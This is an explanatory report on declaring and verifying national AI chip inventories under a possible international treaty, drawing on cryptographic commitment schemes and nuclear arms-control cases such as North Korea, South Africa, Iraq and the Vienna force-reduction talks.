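*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry in which chip makers report how many AI chips they produce, their specifications and who buys them. Auditors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. If a state understated its imports, its declaration would conflict with the chip makers' reports. The registry would be less useful for smuggled chips, because it would list them as sold to the front company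 that bought them, and it would cover Huawei only if China made Huawei report.

#### Hiding the make of a chip

A state that declares only H100-equivalents doesn't reveal which chips it has. This protects its suppliers, so the state has less reason to understate its compute. But readers can't check the conversion, and the state can pick whichever one suits it.

Even a careful definition can leave a state some choice over the total it declares. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity, "or" 15,840 units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The two are the same for an H100. But Nvidia's newer B300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly two and a half H100s by the first measure and well over three by the second, if the owner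 bases the calculation on 4-bit speed. A country with 100,000 B300s could therefore change its total by around 100,000 H100-equivalents by switching measures, without breaking the rule. The drafters could fix this by deleting one of the measures.

A sensible compromise is for states to publish their total compute in common units and list the chip types in a confidential annex, whose figures must add up to the same total. This doesn't settle who can read the annex.

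Negotiators also have to choose which chips to include. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could start with the newest AI chips and add older ones later, because including consumer graphics cards would add a huge number of devices. Starting small makes the first declaration easier and more accurate, but it gives a state a reason to hide its older chips until it knows whether they will have to be declared.

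### Who goes first, and from what date

If one state declares before the other, the second can adjust its number in response. If the first declares 3 million, a rival with 2.6 million that wants prestige can claim 3.1 million, and a rival with 3.5 million that doesn't want to look like the leader can claim 2.9 million. The first state may expect this and misstate its own figure in advance.

Simultaneous exchange removes the temptation to tailor a declaration after reading the other side's. It is somewhat less flexible, because neither side can ask how the other has interpreted an unclear rule and then adjust its own count. A shared deadline doesn't make an exchange simultaneous. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives every member 120 days to submit its register, but the treaty body would pass each register to the United States and China. If China filed on day 60, the United States would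 have two months to read the Chinese register before submitting its own.

The baseline date matters more. A date that has already passed would stop states from moving chips out of reach before the count, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks, and from rushing to buy chips to raise a future allowance.

However, an old baseline date disadvantages countries whose compute is growing quickly. China's official total nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so moving the baseline back by a year would cut its starting figure by almost two-thirds. Beijing would either reject the date or inflate its count of the chips it owned in 2025. Records for a past date may also be poor, since Chinese officials have given different totals for the same day.

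The best time for a declaration may be before negotiators have discussed any limits, because a government doesn't yet know which lie would help it. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to base allowances on the declared total, giving the state a net incentive of 2 to inflate, or to make it destroy a share of that total, giving it a net incentive of 2 to understate. On average the two cancel, and the state does best to tell the truth. If it is 75% sure the treaty will base allowances on the total, its expected net incentive to inflate is 1, and with k = 10 it inflates by 100,000 chips instead of the 200,000 it would add if it were certain. Governments will guess at the treaty's terms, so an early declaration reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

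States could also file in stages. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, even though the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so this schedule would cover most of the compute almost immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives a dishonest state more time to hide chips and set up secret sites.

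### Protecting chips that a state declares

Even if the declaration were otherwise well designed, export controls would still give a state a reason to hide smuggled chips. The obvious remedy is a promise that nobody will be penalized for a chip the state declares by a certain date. If this promise reduced the harm to the state from declaring another million from 4 to 1.5 in the confidential inventory example, the state would leave out 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 150,000.

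The promise rewards people who broke the rules. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute in China is worth around $20 billion at H100 prices, and the buyers would keep it, while competitors who obeyed the law used weaker chips. Worse, anyone who expected an amnesty would have a reason to smuggle more chips before it began. Protection therefore needs a cut-off date that has already passed when officials first mention it, and evidence of when each chip arrived.

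Immunity from prosecution does little for most of the buyers, because they are in China, where American prosecutors can't reach them. They have more to fear from BIS learning how the chips got in and closing the route, which immunity doesn't prevent. A promise not to act on the information would be hard to enforce, because BIS would still know the route and officials could say they had learned of it elsewhere. So protection works best together with common units or a neutral reader, which keep the sensitive details from BIS.

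American officials would also want to keep the right to punish sellers. They could protect the holder of a declared chip and still prosecute the smuggler who sold it, as long as they used evidence other than the declaration. This would preserve some deterrence, although a buyer who depends on the same smuggler for spare parts may still choose not to declare the chip.

Scher and colleagues mostly rely on payment. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored sites. They could also buy broken chips at a discount to stop anyone from repairing them in secret. But the same appendix recommends sting operations in which officials pretend to buy or sell unregistered chips. An owner with 50 smuggled H100s who hears that the government is buying might reasonably wonder whether the offer is a sting.

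Access to future chips is a different kind of reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with internationally certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips, and that a registry should give each of the newest chips a unique number. An honest declaration could then help a country that depends on imports gain chips rather than lose them. This might not appeal to China, which is trying to stop depending on American chips. The proposal could also lead importers to exaggerate how well they track their chips.

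### Committing now and revealing later

A state may be willing to write an honest inventory but not to let a rival read it yet. Cryptography can separate writing the inventory from revealing it. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed a method for doing this with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all of its nuclear sites, but from North Korea's point of view, such a declaration would be a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

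The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, but it is infeasible to recover the file from the hash or to find two files with the same hash. A state could therefore write its inventory and hand over only the hash. When it later reveals the inventory, the other side can compute the hash again to check whether the text has changed.

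Philippe and colleagues hash the entry for each site separately, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string remains. They do this because a single hash of all the entries would force the state to reveal everything at once. The state hands over only the final string at the start. To reveal one entry while keeping the others hidden, it shows that entry and the few neighbouring hashes that the reader needs to recompute the final string.

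They also lay a grid over North Korea, with an entry for each of 151,200 points about a mile apart. Almost all the entries state that nothing is there, but readers can't tell which ones, so they don't learn how many sites exist. If American intelligence suspects a particular valley, North Korea can open the entry for that point and prove whether it had listed a site there. A similar grid over China would have about 8 million points, which an ordinary computer could process quickly.

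Each entry includes a random number from the state. Without it, a rival could guess likely entries, such as "no site here", hash the guesses and look for a match. The inspectors add a second random number, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving it. Entries can also have layers. For a data centre, the first layer might give the operator and the site's status, and the second the number and type of chips.

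#### What a commitment proves

Opening an entry proves that the state wrote it before handing over the final string and hasn't changed it since. The entry could still be false, or the list incomplete.

The chance of catching a lie therefore depends on who chooses the entries to check. Suppose a state lists 500 data centres and gives false chip counts for 25 of them. If inspectors open 20 entries at random and visit those sites, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one lie. If the state chooses the 20, they will find none. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea would want to choose the entries itself, perhaps starting with well-known sites. Harack and colleagues warn that if nobody opens an escrow's contents, either at random or in response to a challenge, the escrow could simply keep a lie hidden for longer.

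Choosing sites at random from the list also can't find a data centre that isn't on it. To find one, someone has to suspect a location and ask the state whether it listed the site. If the state can't show that it did, an inspection has to follow, and this risk gives the state a reason to make the list complete from the start.

A commitment reduces the fear of immediate harm, so it mainly reduces understatement. The fear returns as disclosure approaches, but by then the chips may be old and the smuggling route closed. The drawback is delay, because a state whose false entry stays sealed for a year has ample time for a secret ninety-day training run.

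Commitments also solve two of the timing problems. Two states can exchange commitments first and inventories afterwards, so neither can adjust its figures in response to the other's. A state can also commit to its inventory before negotiations begin, which fixes a baseline without revealing it.

#### When the chips move

The North Korean plan relied on weapons staying where they were. Companies move and replace chips all the time, so a sealed inventory would soon be out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that could handle these changes. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments in which every new entry builds on the previous ones, so nobody can rewrite its history without being detected. With each update, the state also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing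 the data. The statement might be that a warhead hasn't moved to a forbidden place.

For compute, the most useful proof would show that the sealed site counts add up to the declared total, or to less than a treaty limit. This would enforce the rule that the inventory must match the published figure, without anyone reading the inventory. Harack and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs too slow for most checks on AI training, but adding up a few thousand numbers takes far less computation.

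The proof would apply to the numbers in a database, which might be wrong. Perry argues that the American and Russian warhead databases are probably accurate, because a government that kept false records could lose track of a nuclear weapon. National chip counts have no such safeguard. Companies know where their chips are, since they need to bill customers and repair servers, but China's ministry seems to depend on periodic reports from people with reasons to exaggerate. A chip passport would be more trustworthy if each company's own system issued it.

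Both states also have to trust the hash function. If one of them secretly knew how to find two files with the same hash, it could prepare two inventories and reveal whichever suited it. Researchers showed that an older function, SHA-1, has this kind of weakness by making two different PDFs with the same hash. Perry combines an American and a Russian function, so that the commitment remains secure as long as either function does. The United States and China could do the same with their own national standards.

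### Three proposals compared

Researchers have made three proposals for what states should declare in an AI agreement, though with different purposes in mind. They aren't fully independent, because Aaron Scher worked on two of them and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on a different two.

| Proposal | What the state declares | Smallest activity covered | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|---|
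| Harack and colleagues | How it trains and uses models in data centres | Open to negotiation, possibly including small data centres | Mostly automated tests, with the rival learning only the result |
| Baker and colleagues | The models, data and code it runs on a large scale | Thousands of advanced chips for several months | As few people as possible, through technology that protects secrets |
| Scher and colleagues | Every chip cluster, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | The treaty body, the United States and China |

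Only the draft treaty would directly produce a national inventory. The other two proposals would count chips to check that the state has declared all its uses of them. An undeclared data centre would defeat all three, but a state under the draft treaty would have the most reason to hide one, because its rival would see the whole register.

A training declaration can reveal far more than a chip count. The complete training plan that Harack and colleagues describe includes the data, algorithms and settings, which is enough to reproduce the model. To protect the plan, they would have the state commit to it with a hash, and its contents would then be tested inside a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. In the strictest version, a human assessor who viewed the material could send out only a yes or a no. No such data centre exists, and Harack and colleagues describe its security problems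 as unsolved.

They also suggest letting each state exempt a limited number of sites or workloads at first. This is a good idea for compute declarations because a government with three secret military clusters could exempt them instead of lying about them. Readers would know that three sites were missing, which is much better than a total that leaves them out without saying so. But the number and size of the exemptions would give some indication of how much compute goes to the military, so a state might split or merge sites to disguise it. Scher and colleagues would instead require sensitive sites to be registered, but with fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring.

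Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, don't expect states to accept a full register immediately. They imagine the two powers starting with limited declarations about chips, then exchanging confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries might volunteer the number of large data centres they have. Coarse figures make it easier to begin, but a state that inflated its first total would later have to invent chips for the register or admit that it had lied.

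### What happened when governments asked companies

A government can't produce a complete national total without reports from companies. The United States and the European Union have both tried to require such reports.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule based on an executive order President Joe Biden had signed the previous October. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same applied to acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity, with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies.

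The proposed US rule's cluster threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's threshold. At 8-bit precision it was only about 51,000. The proposal didn't specify a precision, so the owner of a cluster of 80,000 H100s could have argued that it was above or below the threshold. The US government could have used the rule to learn about the largest clusters, but the reports would have added up to much less than the national total. Including planned clusters could have raised the reported total.

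That same month, Belfield treated company reporting as a foundation for more ambitious steps, such as anonymised reports on how data centres use their chips, and eventually inspections. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and BIS never made the rule final. A treaty partner would want the duty to report to be set in a law that the next president couldn't revoke alone.

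Under an EU directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, must report to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024, but only about a third of those required to report did so. One likely reason is that member states had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, so many countries had little to enforce.

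Missing reports make a total hard to correct. Suppose a third of sites reply and an analyst multiplies their combined capacity by three. The estimate will be about right if those sites are typical. But if they are the largest sites and hold 60% of all capacity, the estimate will be 80% too high, even though every operator who replied told the truth.

The EU exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection from its reporting rules, and it publishes totals by country instead of figures for individual sites. Publishing only totals protects operators' secrets, but it also stops outsiders from noticing that a particular building is missing. The larger gap is that the reporting form leaves out the number of accelerators in each data centre. The EU wanted to reduce energy use, so the form covers electricity, water, waste heat and general server capacity. Even a complete set of replies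 wouldn't show how much AI compute Europe holds.

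## Checking declarations and handling errors

Checks make others more likely to expose a false declaration. As in the earlier model, they work better against declared chips that don't exist than against chips that a state has left out.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, treats incorrect and incomplete declarations as separate problems. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. An inflated chip total is incorrect, while a list that leaves out a data centre is incomplete even if every entry is correct. If a state lists a data centre but declares too few chips for it, that entry is incorrect, and a visit would expose the error.

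### How detail exposes a false number

A declaration that lists compute at each site is easier to disprove than one that gives only a national total. Similarly, Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that if Russia had to declare the number of missiles at each base, a visit to one base could show that the declaration was false. Details in a declaration can also contradict other documents. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers said it was for filtering acid. The IAEA cited this in a report concluding that Syria had very probably tried to build a secret reactor.

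Inspectors don't have to visit every site. In the earlier example of a state that gives false counts for 25 of its 500 data centres, inspectors who visit 43 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one false count. Visiting about 55 raises the chance to 95%. The IAEA aims for 90 to 95% with the most sensitive nuclear material, because further measurements add little.

It also combines two kinds of measurement. Quick checks of many containers reveal a few that are nearly empty, and precise checks of a random sample reveal small amounts missing from many containers. Chip inspectors could similarly check many halls for empty racks and count every chip in a few racks chosen at random.

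The direction of the errors is also evidence of whether they are deliberate. Suppose inspectors found fewer chips than declared at 16 of 20 sites. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, they would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. But honest mistakes can lean one way. When a country is adding chips quickly, its paperwork lags behind, so its declarations are too low.

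### What each check can test

| Check | Do the declared chips exist? | Are any chips missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Shows that someone delivered them, perhaps years ago | Good for chips with a known buyer, poor for resold or domestic ones |
| Power use | Sets a maximum for each site | Reveals large users of electricity, but not what they use it for |
| Satellite images | Shows the building, but not its contents | Good for large sites |
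| Routine inspections | Yes, at the sites inspectors visit | Only at those sites |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Yes | One place at a time |

Sales records are the best place to start looking for missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unexplained. That would be a small error for the United States, but if all of those chips were in China, China's latest official total would be too low by almost a third.

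Electricity data is more useful for catching inflated declarations. Ten thousand H100s draw at least 10 megawatts, so a site with a 10-megawatt connection can't be running 50,000 of them. Low consumption doesn't prove that the chips are absent, because idle chips use less power. High consumption doesn't prove that a site has AI chips, either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more. Smelters and paper mills also run day and night. Investigators can use a list of heavy electricity users to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what each site contains.

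In one test with a small sample, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this and other evidence that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They are much less confident about sites that a state conceals, although they think it would have difficulty hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents.

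Inspections are most useful inside known buildings, where the other methods are weakest. They have rarely uncovered unknown sites. The American–Soviet missile treaties that allowed inspections set quotas of 10 to 28 a year, all at declared sites, and left the search for secret sites to satellites and spies. Baker found that the IAEA learns about secret facilities mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. It then investigates, which matters because other governments may not believe an accusation that comes only from a rival's spies.

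### Do inspections leave understatement as the main problem?

Suppose one state lists 500 data centres, 50 of which are empty. If inspectors visit 20 of the 500 at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one empty site. If a second state leaves 50 real data centres off its list, 20 visits to listed sites have no chance of finding any of them. Inspecting listed sites therefore discourages inflation far more than omission.

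The nuclear record supports this argument. No country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections, which began about fifty years ago. But the agency repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, most seriously in Iraq before 1991, and governments then gave it more power to look beyond declared sites. The record is imperfect evidence about inflation, because few countries under nuclear inspection wanted to appear to have more plutonium than they had, but it does show that regular inspections can discourage cheating at declared sites.

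A state that omits data centres from its declaration also risks getting caught. If satellites, spies and whistleblowers had an independent 5% chance of finding each of the 50 omitted data centres, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would prove the declaration false, but it wouldn't reveal how many chips the state had left out.

Whether it is easier to understate or inflate a declaration also depends on where the chips come from. Sales records make it hard for a country that buys all its chips from Nvidia to understate its total, but without inspections it could more easily exaggerate how many of those chips still work. Sales records would be less useful for finding undeclared chips in China, because some of its chips are made domestically or smuggled in.

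Inspections also can't settle disputes about what should count, such as chips in a finished hall without power. So the argument holds for declared chips that don't exist, but not for every inflated number. With frequent inspections and clear counting rules, the main remaining bias would probably be understatement from sites left out of declarations. Public totals that nobody inspects, including China's, can err in either direction.

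### North Korea's hundred grams

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, all in the spring of 1990. Inspectors took wipe samples from inside the sealed boxes where workers had handled the fresh plutonium, then sent them to laboratories.

One form of plutonium slowly turns into americium. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was purified. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the samples indicated separate rounds of purification in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Traces of plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium that North Korea had shown inspectors, so some of the waste had probably come from other fuel.

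North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had got mixed in. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the samples from the boxes. The evidence contradicted the declaration but did not show whether tens of grams or several kilograms of plutonium were missing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to examine two places where it suspected North Korea had stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites and that the agency had used information from another country, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. On 1 April the agency's board found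 North Korea in breach of its obligations. The board didn't have to prove that the country had hidden plutonium, because refusing access was itself a breach.

The penalties North Korea faced were weak. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. The United States had been seeking UN sanctions but stopped after North Korea agreed to freeze its programme. By August the two governments had agreed that a settlement should include modern reactors built with Western help.

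The americium that builds up in plutonium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated, but a chip contains no similar evidence of when it arrived. Inspectors might instead use invoices, delivery records and electricity bills, provided they can get them from someone other than the government that made the declaration.

### South Africa's old records

South Africa's declaration also appeared to contain a discrepancy, but the outcome was very different. The country had built six nuclear weapons and parts of a seventh, then dismantled them before it accepted full inspections in September 1991. Its first inventory listed the uranium but not the weapons, which the rules didn't require it to declare.

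Inspectors tested the inventory by comparing the uranium that had gone into South Africa's enrichment plants with what had come out, and the amounts didn't match. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggested that poor accounting might be the cause, because the main plant had never properly measured its leftover uranium, which its managers considered almost worthless. Other records supported the declaration, including data on the plant's electricity use since 1980.

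President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. Inspectors examined thousands more operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and the gap shrank substantially. That September, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant could have produced about as much weapons-grade uranium as South Africa had declared. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* instead attributes the match to counting previously unreported uranium from the weapons. The IAEA's account is more convincing, because the agency reports that this uranium was already in the original inventory.

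Luck as well as goodwill helped the inspectors in South Africa. The rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the 1970s. It had destroyed most of its weapons documents, which made the weapons programme harder to verify. Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector there, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. Even with South Africa's full cooperation, the IAEA didn't conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, which is the broadest assurance it gives.

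South Africa refused to say who had supplied its programme, because the suppliers could have been prosecuted under sanctions. Inspectors accepted this, and Kelley says it didn't stop them from resolving the case. This suggests that a state declaring its chips could account for smuggled ones without naming the smugglers. The comparison has limits, since nobody expected South Africa's suppliers to keep delivering.

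### Iraq and the price of admitting a lie

Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Iraq had lied about having the weapons, and because it destroyed them without inspectors, it couldn't easily prove that they were gone.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that this left Iraq's leaders with no good choice, because revealing more about the old programmes would give other countries more reason to keep the sanctions in place, but the sanctions would stay anyway if they kept denying everything. Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials still behaved as though they had something to hide. She attributes part of the problem to leaders who couldn't fully control their subordinates, and in a later talk she described disputes within the Iraqi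 state about what to disclose.

Admitting a mistake can make a state look more suspicious. Suppose readers think that 20% of states are hiding chips. Each year, 10% of honest states correct a mistake, and 30% of the states hiding chips admit to some of them. Readers should then put the chance that a state issuing a correction is still hiding more chips at 43%. An honest state that finds a mistake may therefore prefer to say nothing.

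If corrections become routine, making one no longer suggests that a state is hiding chips. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a given state is hiding chips, and every state has to review its inventory each year. If 60% of honest states then correct something, compared with 50% of those hiding chips, a correction lowers that chance to 17%.

Iraq cooperated far more in early 2003, and inspectors documented that it had no nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded. Kelley concludes that some governments may not accept even successful disarmament. Rules for correcting declarations can't help much if a rival has already decided what to believe.

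### Two counts of the same armies

Disputes over declared totals can also outlast the negotiations that the totals were meant to support. In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. Seven years later, diplomats from nineteen countries were still meeting every week, according to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981).

In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO estimated the same forces at about 960,000. The two sides later accepted a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each, so the Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 by its own count and 260,000 by NATO's. They never agreed on how much of the gap came from different counting rules and how much from false numbers. The political scientist Christoph Bluth found in Eastern archives that the Pact wanted to preserve its military advantages.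 A low count would have helped it do so, but this doesn't prove that the count was false.

Washington eventually tried to get around the dispute. According to a memo in the CIA's archive, it privately told Moscow that the West would stop insisting on agreed troop numbers before signing a treaty if the Soviet Union accepted reductions that others could verify. But *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the talks as still fruitless after almost 15 years.

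In 1988 and 1989, before new talks on weapons across a larger part of Europe, both alliances published counts of their own forces and each other's. The table uses figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| | Pact forces, counted by the Pact | Pact forces, counted by NATO | NATO forces, counted by NATO | NATO forces, counted by the Pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
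| Artillery | 71,560 | 43,400 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,876 | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,130 |

The Warsaw Pact declared more tanks than NATO thought it had, but it also credited NATO with almost twice as many as NATO counted for itself. This made the Pact look less threatening, because its advantage was less than two to one by its own figures and about three to one by NATO's. Different counting rules, such as how to treat equipment in storage, explain some of the gap. A government could similarly make its own compute look less threatening by publishing high estimates of a rival's, without misreporting its own.

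An American official said the new Eastern figures were "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quoted Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's warning that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". The 1990 treaty set fixed ceilings on weapons, so the two sides didn't have to agree on each other's past totals to decide what each could keep. A treaty that required every state to cut its compute by a fifth would revive the Vienna dispute, because the size of each cut would depend on the starting total.

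### Rules for mistakes

A treaty needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy that inspectors will accept. The IAEA bases its tolerance on the amount of material needed for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, although critics think a weapon could be made with less.

The equivalent for compute would be the number of chips that could be used to do something dangerous. About 3,250 H100s running for ninety days at 40% of their 16-bit peak could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That many chips is 0.15% of China's latest official total. Chinese officials have given totals for the same day that differ by 217,000 H100-equivalents, so they can't yet count anywhere near that precisely. A tolerance of 2% would be easier to meet, but it would let about 44,000 chips go missing, enough to perform more than 10²⁶ operations in ninety days.

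No single tolerance suits every count, so inspectors could demand nearly exact counts at each site, where they can check them, and accept a wider margin for the national total. If a discrepancy exceeds the margin, inspectors should ask questions before making accusations, as the IAEA does by first asking the state for an explanation and repeating measurements. South Africa's case shows why this is worthwhile.

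States should also be able to correct their declarations at fixed times without penalty, if they submit documents explaining each change. They should keep the original entries, along with the records and broken chips that support them, so that inspectors can tell whether a correction reflects a late delivery or a falsified record. A correction filed after inspectors have asked about a site deserves less credit than one filed beforehand.

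Challenges to a declaration need deadlines. Inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration emerged in July 1992, and the IAEA's board found a breach nine months later. In that time, a laboratory could complete three ninety-day training runs. Some IAEA agreements allow inspectors to visit additional locations with 24 hours' notice, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would require at least 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. Quick access seems essential for compute, and the rules should state in advance that intelligence tips can justify a visit and that calling a site military can't prevent one.

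Inspectors also have to use their powers. The IAEA has long had the right to demand special inspections but, according to Kelley, has used it only twice, in Romania and North Korea. He thinks it has in practice given up the right. Regular challenges, including some at sites that nobody strongly suspects, would make each one less insulting.

A state should lose much more when others discover its mistake than when it admits the mistake itself. If it faces a 30% chance of discovery and a penalty of 10, its expected loss from staying silent is 3, so it has reason to confess only if it would lose less than that by confessing. North Korea's penalty was too small to give it that reason, while Iraq had little to gain by confessing because the sanctions continued either way. Penalties that rise in steps, starting with extra inspections, would leave a state with something to lose after its first offence.

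### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help tell underground tests from earthquakes but would also create chances to spy. Later that year the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

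Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that advances in AI could make this old problem worse. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its chips are unreliable or how quickly a country could turn them to military use. A state also has to worry about what better software will extract from the data in ten years.

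In his account, the monitored state responds by providing less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the monitored state more afraid of spying. Suppose one government insists on at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and the other accepts at most a 40% chance of losing an important secret. Under the proposed monitoring, these chances are 50% and 30%, so the first government objects. Better software raises them to 70% and 50%, which satisfies the first government but exceeds the second's limit.

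Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that this cycle is inevitable. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s because it feared spying, but accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, which let governments learn that the risks were tolerable. But the inspectors of medium-range missiles mostly counted them and measured them with simple tools, and learned little else from the measurements.

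### Checks that reveal less

The usual reply to Daley's concern is to design equipment that can't collect the secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that would record how much energy chips use and how much data they exchange, and show whether anyone had tampered with them. The meters couldn't record what the chips were computing. The board also describes confidential computing, in which two parties agree on a program, each supplies private data, and both learn only the result. It doubts that current versions could withstand every state's attacks.

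Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within five years if they worked on it seriously, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would be using the same technology. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed widely about checks built into chips. Some thought companies could mass-produce them within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought they were impossible.

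Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that states may not use verification equipment even if it works. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices to check material from nuclear weapons without showing inspectors classified details. They declared the project a success but never used the devices. Kelley says the risk of leaking weapon designs to foreign inspectors still seemed too great.

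Daley proposes that monitoring channels should be "filterable", meaning the monitored state could check what the channels collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. He admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state.

His example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which requires evidence about what chips are doing. An inspector who only checks a chip count can read serial numbers without seeing any data, so limited disclosure looks feasible much sooner for counting chips.

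It is harder to limit what a search for missing chips reveals, because governments combine sales records, electricity data, satellite images and intelligence. A filter on the inspectors' equipment doesn't control what an intelligence agency infers from those other sources. A state might therefore accept cameras in every declared data centre but refuse to hand over its national electricity records, which would help others find the data centres it hadn't declared.
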